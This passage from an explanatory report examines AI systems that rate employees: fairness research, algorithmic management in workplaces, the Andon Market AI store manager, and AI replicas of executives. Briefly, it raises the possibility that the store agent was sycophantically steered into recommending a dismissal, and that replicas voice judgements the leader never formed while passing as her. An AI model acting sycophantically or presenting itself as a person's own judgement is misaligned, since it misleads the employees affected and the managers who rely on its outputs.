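| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They cared least about the audit, which may improve a system for everyone but gives a rejected applicant nothing to use.

People valued an appeal about equally when the system made more mistakes, although they should have valued it more if they wanted it to reverse those mistakes. As wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the value of an appeal changed by 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, so they could conclude that any change was small, not just that they had failed to find one. The audit and the option of a human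 evaluation also held their value. The value of having a human decide fell by 4.6 points, when it should have risen if people wanted a human to correct errors, but that result depended on the statistical model.

The idea that people value appeals only because they correct errors fits the results poorly, as a rough calculation shows. In this study, each percentage point of wrongful rejections changed the chance of choosing a system by about 1.4 points. If appeals reversed half of the wrongful rejections, they would spare 5% of qualified applicants when the error rate was 10%, and 15% when it was 30%. Offering an appeal should then have raised the chance of choosing a system by about 7 points at the lower error rate and 21 at the higher one, but the increase was about 15 points at both.

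The result doesn't prove that people value an appeal for its own sake. Job seekers may have doubted that reviews would work well at a company whose system made so many mistakes. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. The descriptions didn't tell them how good the reviews were or how long they took. The choices were also hypothetical, and an employee who dislikes how her company rates her can't leave as easily as an applicant can choose a different company.

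Respondents to the same survey rated whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, which is close to what legitimacy means here. The average rating was 2.85 out of 5, lower than the 3.24 for willingness to apply. About 8% of respondents doubted the employer's right but said they would still apply. Brandt's company therefore shouldn't conclude that staff accept the replica just because they keep working there.

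### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Progress towards a pickaxe is easy to measure, and Lee's participants didn't object to algorithms doing work that seemed mechanical. Deciding whether Nadia was right to spend three weeks with the support team is closer to the judgements they wanted a person to make. Employees might accept an AI that counts contracts but object if it rated their "overall contribution".

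Outcomes also matter. According to *High procedural fairness*, an unfavourable outcome reduces people's support for a decision, and for the organisation behind it, less when they think the procedure was fair. But a fair procedure also gives the outcome a greater effect on how people see themselves. Someone who gets a low rating from a biased boss can blame the boss, but if Nadia believes the replica is impartial, she may accept its mistaken 2 as an accurate rating of her work.

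The experiments also differ in what people know about the reasons for a decision. Neither AI manager in Minecraft explained its ratings. Workers may have found the rule-based AI easier to understand because its ratings followed their visible progress, but the researchers didn't test this. An explanation can also backfire. If Nadia suspects that the algorithm ignores context, telling her that she got a 2 for signing 8 of 12 contracts will confirm her suspicion. She would need to see that the evaluator had considered her work with the support team, which it can't do if nobody gave it that information.

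In the hiring study, an appeal was the most valuable feature apart from a human decision and fewer errors, but nobody in the Minecraft study could contest a rating. According to Wang and colleagues, *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found that rejected loan applicants cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Workers might accept an AI evaluator that offers a quick and serious review more readily than a human manager who never reconsiders.

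The results also differ because the researchers asked about different things. Bankins and colleagues measured respectful treatment, and people generally preferred humans. The fairness questions in the Minecraft study covered the procedure and the result but not respect. A worker could think an AI's rating was justified and still feel slighted by it. No experiment appears to have varied the task, outcome, explanation and chance of appeal together in staff evaluations, so it isn't clear which matters most.

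### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Nearly all of this research is about perceptions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) state in *An integrative framework* that they study people's perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it. That focus is reasonable for psychologists who want to explain behaviour, but it tempts employers to make evaluations feel fairer instead of making them fairer, which often costs more.

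MacCoun calls procedural fairness "double-edged" because people's concern for voice and respect helps institutions govern by consent but also leaves people open to manipulation. Suppose the replica invites Nadia to comment on her rating of 2, thanks her warmly and explains the rating politely, but leaves it unchanged, and no person ever reads her comments. At another company, an employee in the same position gets a curt two-line message saying her rating is now a 4, because someone checked her story with her boss. Nadia might well give her employer the better score in a staff survey, although only the other company corrected its mistake.

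Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their experiment, and warn that AI which seems impartial could allow "silent exploitation". Anger at an unfair boss is unpleasant and sometimes misplaced, but it limits how unfairly the boss can act and exposes mistakes. If Nadia is angry enough to complain, Brandt may hear about the rating and remember the phone call. The wrong rating stays on file, without the company ever finding out, if she calmly accepts it.

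A company that wants to know whether its evaluations are fair has to look beyond surveys and complaints. It can count how many appeals lead to a changed rating. It should also take a random sample of unchallenged ratings and ask each employee and their manager whether the file left out anything important. Employees who wrongly believe their rating was fair will turn up only among the unchallenged ratings.

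A company that finds a mistake in an evaluation also has an obligation to put it right. If it raises Nadia's rating to a 4 after paying the year's bonuses, it still owes her the difference in her bonus. Robert and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on designing fair AI for organisations. Eighteen dealt with distributing outcomes fairly, but none covered compensating people after an unfair decision or punishing whoever was responsible.

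## What software that manages workers has done in real workplaces

Workers in the Minecraft experiment lost only a small bonus for a bad rating, but people in real jobs can lose their income because of a score that software gave them. Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Most of these systems apply a company's rules to data such as working time, speed or customer ratings, and don't imitate a particular executive.

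### How common it is and what managers think of it

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The table gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind.

| Country | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring them | Evaluating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
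| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The definition is broad enough to include any firm whose software draws up shifts or records working hours, with or without AI. Software that evaluates workers, as a replica would, is much rarer outside the United States. Across the six countries, firms were also less likely to have tools for penalising poor work (14%) than for rewarding good work (23%). In the United States, more than three-quarters of the managers surveyed said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools on the OECD's list, which includes performance leaderboards and software that checks the tone of calls and emails.

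Of managers who use software to manage workers, 60% said their own decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or an increase.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers also had at least one worry about the tools. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Another 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, and the same share worried about workers' health. Almost 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, so most of those who found accountability unclear must have worked at firms that had one.

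The OECD surveyed the managers who choose and use these tools, not the workers subject to them. A newer European survey covered almost 4,000 people who do paid work through online platforms. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), software tracked the time of about 78% of them, monitored the communications of 67% and recorded the screens or keystrokes of 53%. The survey classed 43% as working under "comprehensive control". The most skilled tasks came with the most intensive management, so this kind of monitoring isn't limited to simple jobs. But online work produces far more data than most office jobs do.

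UNI Europa, a European federation of service unions, reports in *Algorithmic management* that one in three workers is "left in the dark" about how such systems affect them.

### What scoring does to work

Even an accurate score can cause problems if workers can't tell what changes it. *Employee Well-being in the Age of AI* (Sadeghi, 2024) reviews research on TalentFinder, a freelancing platform where people became anxious, even paranoid, about unexplained changes in their scores. Those whose scores dropped without explanation were more likely to leave. A platform has a reason to keep its formula secret, since people who know it can game it, but the secrecy also prevents honest workers from learning how to improve.

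An unexplained score is worse when workers have no way to appeal it. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* reports that drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver the company's packages as independent workers, said the software had marked them down unfairly and ended their work without warning. These are the drivers' own accounts, and some of the low ratings may have been deserved, but a driver who learns of the problem only when the work stops has no chance to show which ones were unfair. In *A window of opportunity at risk*, Witzak (2026) lists the lack of effective appeals among the main problems of platform work, along with limited transparency and unpaid hours spent searching for tasks.

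Ordinary firms use similar methods. At Tesla, one program could mark data labellers as poor performers if they spent too long on a video clip. A second program counted their active time in the labelling software. Seventeen workers said they had to log a minimum of between five and seven and a half active hours a shift, Futurism reports. Six people said that falling even five minutes short could lead to disciplinary action, and that three shortfalls in six months meant dismissal. The company also monitored bathroom breaks. Together, the programs pushed people to work fast, but someone who finished a clip early still had to log the minimum hours.

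Workers can also game a minimum like this, because the software counts activity whether or not it is useful. Amazon's failed leaderboard for AI tokens had the same weakness. People may also drop useful work that the software doesn't count, which is harder to notice. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) reports that employees managed by an algorithm are less likely to help others than those managed by a human. At Tesla, ten minutes spent explaining something to a new colleague would presumably have looked like inactivity. Nadia's three weeks with the support team are a larger example of the same problem.

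Evidence on what happens to supervisors is mixed. CEC European Managers, which represents managers, points out that they remain accountable for results and workplace culture while software produces the ratings. A supervisor then has to defend a score she didn't choose and may be unable to change. Yet the managers in the OECD survey said the tools gave them more freedom to decide. The OECD's figures cover everything from scheduling software to automatic penalties, and tools that decide for a manager may reduce her freedom even if tools that inform her increase it. About a third of the managers said they now needed more social skills, such as empathy and conflict resolution. One possible reason is that they have more upset workers to deal with.

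Some workers welcome software that treats everyone alike. In the research Sadeghi reviews, some saw evaluation by AI as more objective than evaluation by a human boss, and people with favourable attitudes stressed its convenience and rationality. At a company Sadeghi calls BigTech, employees who had helped design the AI systems felt heard and valued. Much of this evidence is about workers' attitudes rather than how objective the systems were.

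### Lower status under an algorithm

Having software for a boss can also lower the status people think their job gives them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of this, all surveys or experiments rather than observations of a workplace. In the first, 229 full-time American employees rated the status their real jobs gave them on a seven-point scale, then rated it again imagining that an AI-based algorithm had replaced their boss. The average fell from 5.14 to 4.67.

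In the second study, people who weren't working full-time considered remote jobs in data management. They expected less status under an algorithm than under a person, by about the same margin. But when the researchers offered them real job advertisements, 51% asked to see the ones with an algorithm as manager. Curiosity may explain this, as may the shortage of work during the pandemic.

The last study used a working AI manager. About 200 people thought up names for a coffee shop. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-3 criticised each person's first idea and then scored a second one out of 50, with a $1 bonus promised for the best fifth. Everyone got feedback from the same software, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a person. Those who knew it came from an algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes lower (3.17, compared with 3.63) and felt that the company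 had treated them with less respect (4.95, compared with 5.49). Because the software was the same, the difference must have come from what people believed about their manager. It didn't depend on how high a score they received.

Jago and colleagues think that having an algorithmic boss lowers a worker's status because people believe algorithms can manage only simple work. In their third study, participants who imagined getting an algorithm as their new boss expected others to see their job as less complex than did those who imagined getting a person (3.84 versus 4.37). The drop in status narrowly missed statistical significance in that study. The fourth study found that people also judge other people's jobs to be simpler when an algorithm manages them.

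This explanation may not last. GPT-3 is several generations old, and as people see AI do difficult work more often, they have less reason to take an AI manager as a sign of an easy job. But better technology wouldn't help if workers are hurt by being denied a manager's time.

### The San Francisco shop

The best-known dismissal involving an AI manager took place in 2026 at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, hired the staff and wrote their attendance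 policy.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna, Andon Labs' AI agent, gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further, partly because the staff handbook was no longer in its working memory. When Andon Labs staff asked it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit, Luna suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after "further guidance" from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs staff checked the legal and ethical implications and carried out the dismissal.

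Reports disagree on whether this amounts to an AI firing someone. Andon Labs announced that "an AI boss has fired a human employee" but also admitted that Luna "needed a nudge" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Luna also advised that the dismissal would be best done in a conversation, which meant that a human would do it. Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) reports only a recommendation. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the people behind the project led Luna to its decision, and calls the shop a stunt.

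Luna was on the fourth rung of the ladder of delegated authority, because it recommended an outcome and people accepted it. This was less authority than co-founder Lukas Petersson had suggested in June 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Moneywise reports that Andon's staff still approve large purchases at the shop. Andon Labs also legally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

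Besides approving the result, people decided when to raise the matter, what to ask Luna, and not to stop at its first answer. The company says its managers intervene only when the AI does something illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, but Luna's patience with a late employee was neither. If Luna was sycophantic, another prompt after it proposed a warning may have been enough to change its answer.

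Petersson concludes instead that the AI was not more ruthless than a human boss, who would have fired the employee much sooner. He may well be right about this employee, since many people would lose their jobs for being late to three-quarters of their shifts. But that doesn't show what Luna would have done if nobody had asked.

Luna's authority over the staff seems to have been weak. Barmann recounts that the employee who had been late asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the purchase and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he'd ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He thought the dismissed colleague had been unreliable, and he was more worried that Luna couldn't run a profitable shop. But Ynetnews reports that employees called working for an algorithm "nauseating"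 and "disgusting". These remarks come from too few people to show how workers generally feel about AI bosses. Most of what is known about the dismissal comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention.

A photograph accompanying KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December 2026 the shop's screen listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Staff still have a boss called Luna, but a different model now makes its judgements and might treat the next late employee more strictly or more leniently.

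### What carries over to a replica

Most deployed systems measure narrow things. Anyone with the shift records could check that an employee was late 17 times, and a driver can at least dispute whether a package arrived. No such record exists for checking a replica's rating of an employee's "overall contribution". Any success companies have had in automating schedules or timekeeping is therefore weak evidence that a replica can judge a manager's performance over a quarter.

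The problems carry over more easily. If TalentFinder's freelancers were anxious about a formula they couldn't see, Nadia has at least as much reason to worry about a score presented as Brandt's opinion. Workers would also feel pressure to do only the work the system records, regardless of whose name is on it.

Other findings may not apply to executive replicas. Many platform workers have no manager they could call, whereas Nadia knows the replica is supposed to give Brandt's judgement and could ask Brandt whether she agrees. It is also uncertain whether employees would feel a loss of status, because Jago and colleagues studied generic algorithms. Employees might feel flattered that a copy of the chief executive reviews their work, though that feeling may not last once they learn that it reviews everyone's. No study appears to have tested this.

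Andon Market also shows how easily an AI's name can hide what people did. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss Nadia and asks Brandt's replica whether she is still a good fit. The replica suggests a warning. The manager adds guidance meant to change the answer and asks again, and this time the replica recommends dismissal. Unless the company keeps every prompt and draft, the file will show only that Brandt's replica recommended dismissing her.

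## What changes when the AI speaks as a named leader

Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, wasn't a copy of anyone, so staff who disliked its decisions could blame the software or the start-up behind it. A replica's decisions carry the name of a real person, whom the staff may know. They might trust the replica because they trust that person, or resent it because the leader left the job to software. The direct evidence is one experiment at a software company, six workshops in which people made up stories about cloned managers, and a set of studies on leaders' attitudes to AI assistants. None of these involved a replica that rated anyone's work.

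### The Wade test

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) examined whether employees at Zapier, an automation software company with more than 700 employees, all working remotely, could tell their chief executive from an AI imitation. They trained a chatbot on chief executive Wade Foster's Slack messages, emails and public statements. Foster and the "Wade Bot" then answered the same questions, and 105 employees guessed who had written each answer.

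Accounts differ slightly on where the questions came from. Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025) says they came from the 105 employees. A blog post, *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking...*, says the researchers picked ten questions from a session with new hires, then invited the whole company to judge the answers.

The employees identified the author correctly 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who recognised the author of 18% of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well. The blog post reports that employees correctly identified 61% of Foster's answers and 57% of the bot's, so they mistook 43% of the bot's answers for Foster's. Those who had worked at Zapier for three years or more did a little better than newer colleagues (62% against 58%), but with 105 people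 that difference could easily be chance.

Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even when Foster had. The belief may not have caused the low ratings, because someone who finds an answer vague may decide that a machine wrote it. So the researchers ran a second study with 218 Americans who didn't know the executives involved. Participants read answers to questions from earnings calls, some by real chief executives and some by an AI imitating them, with labels that didn't always match the author. They rated an answer as less helpful when its label said AI, whoever had written it. The researchers had assigned the labels, so in this study the belief caused the lower ratings.

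Foster's opinion of the bot may matter more for evaluation than either result. He told Harvard Business Review that he never read an answer and thought "That's not me!", but that he sometimes thought "I kind of disagree". The bot lacked the context of his earlier answers, and he suspected that other people wouldn't have noticed. If he is right, the bot copied his style well enough to hide the places where it got his views wrong. Nadia could likewise judge whether a rating from Brandt's replica sounded like Brandt, but she would have to ask Brandt whether it reflected Brandt's opinion.

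### Newer copies of particular people

The Wade Bot ran on a model from 2024 or earlier, now several generations old. Models have since become very good at passing for human. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, an article from UC San Diego, reports that people who chatted with a human and GPT-4.5 at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, provided the researchers had given it a persona to play. But it is harder to convince people who have worked with Brandt that they are talking to her.

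Guo, Zhu and colleagues measured this difference in *Individual Turing Test* (2026). They used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several copies of the volunteer on a small open model. Twelve people then ranked the copies' answers and the volunteer's real answers to 60 prompts by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers who had read a short profile ranked one of the copies above the real person. The other seven, who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, put the real answers first more often than any copy's.

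The copies also failed in different ways. Further training mostly captured the volunteer's tone, while searching the archive for relevant messages mostly captured opinions. When asked whether big or small cities appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities, but the copy that had only the further training replied chattily that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A replica of Brandt with this weakness would sound like her but have either no opinion about Nadia's quarter or the wrong one. Combining the two methods worked best, but the friends still didn't think the result matched the real person.

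*Who are you?* reports a live version of the test with one of its authors as the target. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the author and an AI copy at the same time, and 13 of them identified the author. In ten further rounds, the copy competed against a friend pretending to be the author, and people mistook the copy for the author seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true identification rate of about 43% to 82%, so the copy might be undetectable or fairly easy to spot. Topics such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper also reveal little about how someone judges colleagues.

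Nobody appears to have repeated the Wade test with a current model and a chief executive's own staff. If employees in 2024 could barely tell the replica from the executive, it is unwise to assume that they can now. In practice, they will know that a replica wrote something only if the company tells them.

### The disclosure dilemma

A company that tells staff about the replica can expect them to value its answers less. Disclosure seems to affect evaluative feedback similarly, since people who received GPT-3's criticism of their coffee-shop names felt lower in status when they knew that an algorithm had written it. The company can avoid this only by continuing to deceive employees, who then accept the answers because they wrongly believe the leader wrote them.

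Concealment does more damage when the replica is evaluating someone. Suppose Nadia gets her 2 and thinks Brandt wrote it. She remembers the phone call, concludes that Brandt has gone back on her word, and might start looking for another job. If she knows that a replica drafted the rating, she can consider a more innocent explanation, that the replica had no information about the call, and ask Brandt to correct the rating. Disclosure may also make her trust the rating less, as she should in this case.

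Concealment also leaves the replica without any legitimacy of its own. Nadia can't believe the replica has the right to rate her if she doesn't know it exists. She accepts Brandt's right to rate her, and the company uses that acceptance for the replica's rating instead.

One compromise is to announce that the executive uses AI but not label each message. Foster does roughly this at Zapier, where everyone knows that AI helps him write, though he says he must stand by everything he sends. The compromise looks much worse when a replica sends messages by itself. Participants in the Wade test knew that some answers came from the bot but not which ones, and they wrongly attributed 39% of Foster's own answers to it. So if Brandt writes a thank-you note herself at a company with an unlabelled replica, the recipient may suspect that software produced it. Choudhury similarly warns in Harvard Business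 Review that employees who discover undisclosed AI messages may start to think a bot drafts them all. Labelling the replica's messages therefore protects the value of the ones the executive writes.

How much acceptance a labelled rating would lose is less clear, because the Wade test measured how helpful people found answers to general questions, not how they reacted to ratings. In the Minecraft experiment, workers were less upset by a disappointing rating from the rule-based AI than by one from a person. Disclosure could therefore make a low rating easier to accept and praise less satisfying, which would give a company the most reason to hide the replica when the rating is good.

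The dilemma would largely disappear if the executive read each draft and adopted it as her own, because it could then be truthfully labeled as hers. But reading every draft would use up much of the time the replica was meant to save.

### What managers and workers expect of a clone

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine workplaces with "manager clone agents", which copy a particular manager's way of communicating and deciding. In six two-hour workshops, each participant recalled moments when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, wrote a short story in which a clone took the manager's place, and discussed it with the others.

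Participants expected to trust a clone if they already trusted the manager. A design manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic AI because they would be "talking to someone you know". Hu and colleagues describe this as borrowed credibility, and they think it is fragile because it depends on people assuming that the clone reflects what the manager really thinks, which every strange answer makes harder to believe.

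Workers also read meaning into a manager's decision to send a clone, whatever the clone says. They didn't mind one that filled in for an absent manager or passed on simple information. When it took over a one-to-one conversation, they concluded that their work was unimportant or that they were "unworthy of their manager's time". An editor asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. A product worker pointed out that people use weekly updates and casual chats to make the good impression on their boss that they need for promotion. If Brandt's replica takes over such meetings, Nadia loses her best chance to mention the customer she saved.

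Some workers said they often couldn't tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone. A very realistic clone made it harder to tell, and a few people preferred one that looked like a cartoon or a glowing orb because it seemed less deceptive. Most companies that build replicas of executives are trying to make them realistic. Meta was reportedly aiming for a photorealistic Zuckerberg.

Managers and workers both expected to take the blame for the clone's mistakes. One manager imagined returning to work to find that he had "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". A worker feared that if she revised her work on the clone's advice and it went badly, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." Both could be blamed for the same incident if, for example, Dara AI tells an Uber team to cut a section and the real Khosrowshahi then asks where it is, making the team look careless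 and himself inconsistent.

Participants wanted some meetings to stay human, but they disagreed about which. A vice-president considered onboarding repetitive and happily gave it to the clone, while a worker with a year or two of experience said that new employees in particular needed a real person. Managers usually have the power to settle such disagreements in their own favour, and two participants, one of them a manager, predicted that companies would replace workers who refused to deal with clones. Several people therefore wanted a protected right to ask for a human. Hu and colleagues recommend letting workers keep clones out of evaluation and promotion without the manager's approval each time. They also recommend letting managers reserve certain settings for humans, including performance feedback.

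These are reactions to fiction, and people are often poor at predicting how they will feel about a new technology. The method encourages dramatic stories, such as one about a manager who can no longer remember his new employees' names or faces. Twenty-one of the 23 participants were 33 or younger. Workers may have held back because managers were in the room, although the organisers rotated the speaking order to limit this. A sample of 23 can show what kinds of objection exist but not how common they are. The participants were also mostly thinking of a manager they deal with every week, whereas the replicas companies have built so far copy chief executives, whom many employees have never met.

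### Why leaders hesitate

Leaders share some of these worries. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 2,507 Americans, registering their predictions in advance. They asked about AI assistants that talk to staff on a leader's behalf but don't necessarily imitate the leader. The percentages in the first four rows of the table show how often participants would let an assistant handle the communication.

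| Participants | Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 managers | AI or the manager asks staff for feedback | AI 44% of the time | d = −0.19, against 50% |
| 1,199 adults imagining they were managers | AI that writes warm or distant emails | 32% warm, 22% distant | ηp² = 0.03 |
| The same 1,199 adults | AI that managers can or can't fully control | 29% can, 24% can't | ηp² = 0.007 |
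| 302 managers | AI assistant or human assistant | 41% AI, 49% human | d = −0.27 |
| 599 managers who thought they were leading a real team | Sensitive or operational topics | Chose AI for 31% of sensitive and 71% of operational topics | d = −0.83 |

Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains. Here, warmth explains about 3% and control less than 1%.

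Leaders were reluctant mainly because they wanted to show staff they cared. In the first study, 53% of managers gave this as a reason for not using the AI, and 28% mentioned keeping control of the conversation. In the third, managers thought an AI assistant would show less care than a human one (d = −0.25), which statistically explained part of their preference for the human. They didn't think it would give them noticeably less control (d = −0.10). The evidence on control is therefore mixed, perhaps because leaders feel they give up control whenever someone or something else speaks for them.

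The topic made the largest difference. In the last study, managers decided how to ask their team for feedback on three sensitive topics, such as bullying, and three operational ones, such as deadlines. A separate group of 201 managers had rated how much they would want to show care on each topic, and the sensitive topics scored higher (5.86 out of 7) than the operational ones (4.53).

Managers were still willing to delegate some of the work. In the first study, they would have let the AI do 44% of the asking, and 50% is an arbitrary benchmark for reluctance. In the last study, they handed over almost a third of the sensitive topics, which included mistreatment because of a person's identity. Raveendhran and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed the purpose of the second study because it described the AI's warmth and controllability so openly.

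Leaders' reluctance may not protect employees for long. The leaders wanted to *signal* care, and a warmer email from ChatGPT raised their willingness from 22% to 32%, even though it didn't make the imaginary manager care any more about the overwhelmed employee who received it. As models get better at sounding kind, leaders will have less reason to hold back, but employees who want their manager's attention will be no closer to getting it.

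None of the studies asked leaders to delegate a performance review. A harsh review seems closer to the sensitive topics than to scheduling, but a leader can't tell whether a case is sensitive until she knows what is in it. Brandt might plan to handle the difficult reviews herself and leave the routine ones to her replica, but Nadia's review would look routine because she missed a target and the company has a rule for that.

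### From sending a message to judging a person

Most of the Wade Bot's possible uses involve giving information. If it correctly tells a new employee how Zapier chooses its projects, she can use the answer no matter who wrote it, though she may rate it as less helpful when she learns that a bot did.

An evaluation is partly a report of what someone thinks. "I was impressed by how you kept that customer" means that Brandt noticed Nadia's work and thought well of it. If a replica wrote the sentence and Brandt never considered her work, it is false, even if Brandt would have been impressed. Criticism can be false in the same way. Reading "I was disappointed" in a replica's review can hurt someone for weeks, though the leader may never have felt disappointed.

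The executive may also have no opinion for the replica to copy. A replica of Brandt can be right or wrong about her views on company strategy, which she has explained many times, but she has no view of a junior engineer she has never met. The replica can only predict what she would think if she read the engineer's file. That prediction might be good, but calling it her judgement would mislead the engineer, who would reasonably assume that the chief executive knows who he is.

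Staff can also ignore advice. Foster told Harvard Business Review that Zapier was discussing whether employees could consult the Wade Bot about difficult situations, with disclaimers so that nobody would treat its answers "as my directives". Such a disclaimer suits advice but not a rating that determines a bonus, because if the rating isn't Brandt's decision, the company has to say whose it is.

### What gives someone the right to judge staff

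Employees accept a boss's judgement for several reasons, and a replica doesn't inherit them equally.

A boss has authority partly because of her office. If Brandt resigned, Nadia would accept that the next chief executive could rate her, even if they had never met. A company can delegate this authority, as it does when a deputy writes reviews during a manager's leave. It could in principle authorise a replica too, subject to the law. But the authority would come from the company's decision, so Brandt's name and voice would give the replica no more of it than a generic tool with the same approval. A leader's name and voice can also make a system seem authorised when it isn't. Dara AI sounds like Uber's chief executive, but as far as is publicly known, its opinions have no official standing.

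Staff may also respect a boss's judgement because it has been good in the past. Suppose Brandt has a reputation for spotting talent that other people miss. Her replica deserves some of that respect only if it can spot the same talent. Digital twins tend to do worst at this because their answers drift towards the average. The company therefore has to test the replica's fidelity, since Brandt's reputation is evidence only of her own judgement.

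The third source of authority is the relationship. Brandt knows what she asked of Nadia, and Nadia knows that Brandt usually keeps her word. Each has something to lose if she disappoints the other. A replica can hold records of this relationship, but it isn't part of it. When Brandt told Nadia not to worry about the target, she made something close to a promise. The replica made no such promise, but by giving Nadia a 2, it causes Brandt to break hers without her knowing.

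Hu and colleagues argue that this last source matters most for clones. They suggest that people judge an ordinary algorithm by whether its procedure is fair and predictable, but a clone by whether it is a true extension of someone they know. This seems plausible for a clone of one's own manager, but less so for a company-wide replica. Most of the 3,000 people at Martin Hale's engineering company have no relationship with him for his replica to draw on, so they would have to judge it by his position, his reputation and how fair the procedure looks.

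Companies face a trade-off between how much a replica can benefit from employees' trust in the person it copies and how much time it saves. That trust can help most when the replica copies a manager who works closely with a few people, but such a manager has only a few reviews to write and already knows what should be in them. A replica saves the most time when it applies one executive's judgement to thousands of employees, most of whom have little personal trust in that executive.

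### What a replica can do better than the boss

The workshops and Foster's interview also offer good arguments for replicas, the most obvious being access. Several workers said they hesitated to add to busy managers' burden, and a researcher thought asking a clone would be easier than sending a "cold email". A manager imagined that her team could ask her clone whether she would be comfortable with a decision, and that it would alert her when it needed her authority. She thought this would give her staff more access to her. Without a replica, one of Hale's 3,000 employees would usually get no comments on a design from the top at all. But junior staff may never learn to decide things for themselves if they can always ask a replica.

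A replica can also be more patient. Foster said the Wade Bot is "never angry from a previous meeting" and doesn't judge people for their questions. He said he tries to behave the same way but sometimes fails. A worker otherwise doubtful about clones agreed that one wouldn't lose its temper. An employee who needs to hear the same explanation four times may well learn more from the replica.

Criticism of the boss may be easier too. A software manager in the workshops said that workers have requests they do "not dare to say" directly, and others imagined clones collecting complaints from each department before a general meeting. One participant thought people would feel more listened to than when they fill in a survey. There is some experimental support for this. Raveendhran and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people dealing with technology were less afraid of being judged negatively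 and more willing to disclose things about themselves. The benefit to staff still depends on whether anyone acts on the complaints.

Another worker wanted a clone to "keep the evidence straight" when a boss says different things on different days. This would have helped Nadia more than anything else a replica could do. If she had told Brandt's replica about the phone call that afternoon, and it had asked Brandt to confirm her account, the file would have included the missing fact without the replica having to judge anyone.

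Most of these advantages shrink once the replica also rates people. An employee who knows that it will draft her review has good reason not to tell it that she finds Brandt's strategy confusing, or to ask it questions that make her look incompetent. Being able to ask the same question many times helps her little if the replica keeps a record of it. A company could run two systems, one that gives advice and keeps conversations private and another that drafts ratings. But staff would have to take the company's word that the systems share no information, which would be hard to believe if both spoke in Brandt's voice.

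## Who is responsible for a replica's judgement, and whether sign-off settles it

If Brandt's replica gives Nadia a 2, several people can truthfully say they didn't choose the rating. Brandt never read the file, the personnel department ran the review on schedule, and the firm that built the replica delivered a system that works as contracted. All of them contributed to the result, so it helps to ask separately who can explain the rating, who can correct it and who bears the consequences if it was wrong.

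| | Explain the rating | Correct it | Bear the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt, the principal | Only if she studies the file and forms a view | Yes, once she hears of the mistake | Her reputation and Nadia's trust |
| The employer | Yes, if it kept the data, instructions and drafts | Yes, including any lost bonus | Yes, it has the money |
| The personnel department | The procedure and the 75% rule, but not Brandt's reasons | Only if it may overrule a rating in Brandt's name | Little beyond criticism |
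| The builder | How the system works in general | Future drafts, but not Nadia's rating | Lost business and whatever its contract provides |

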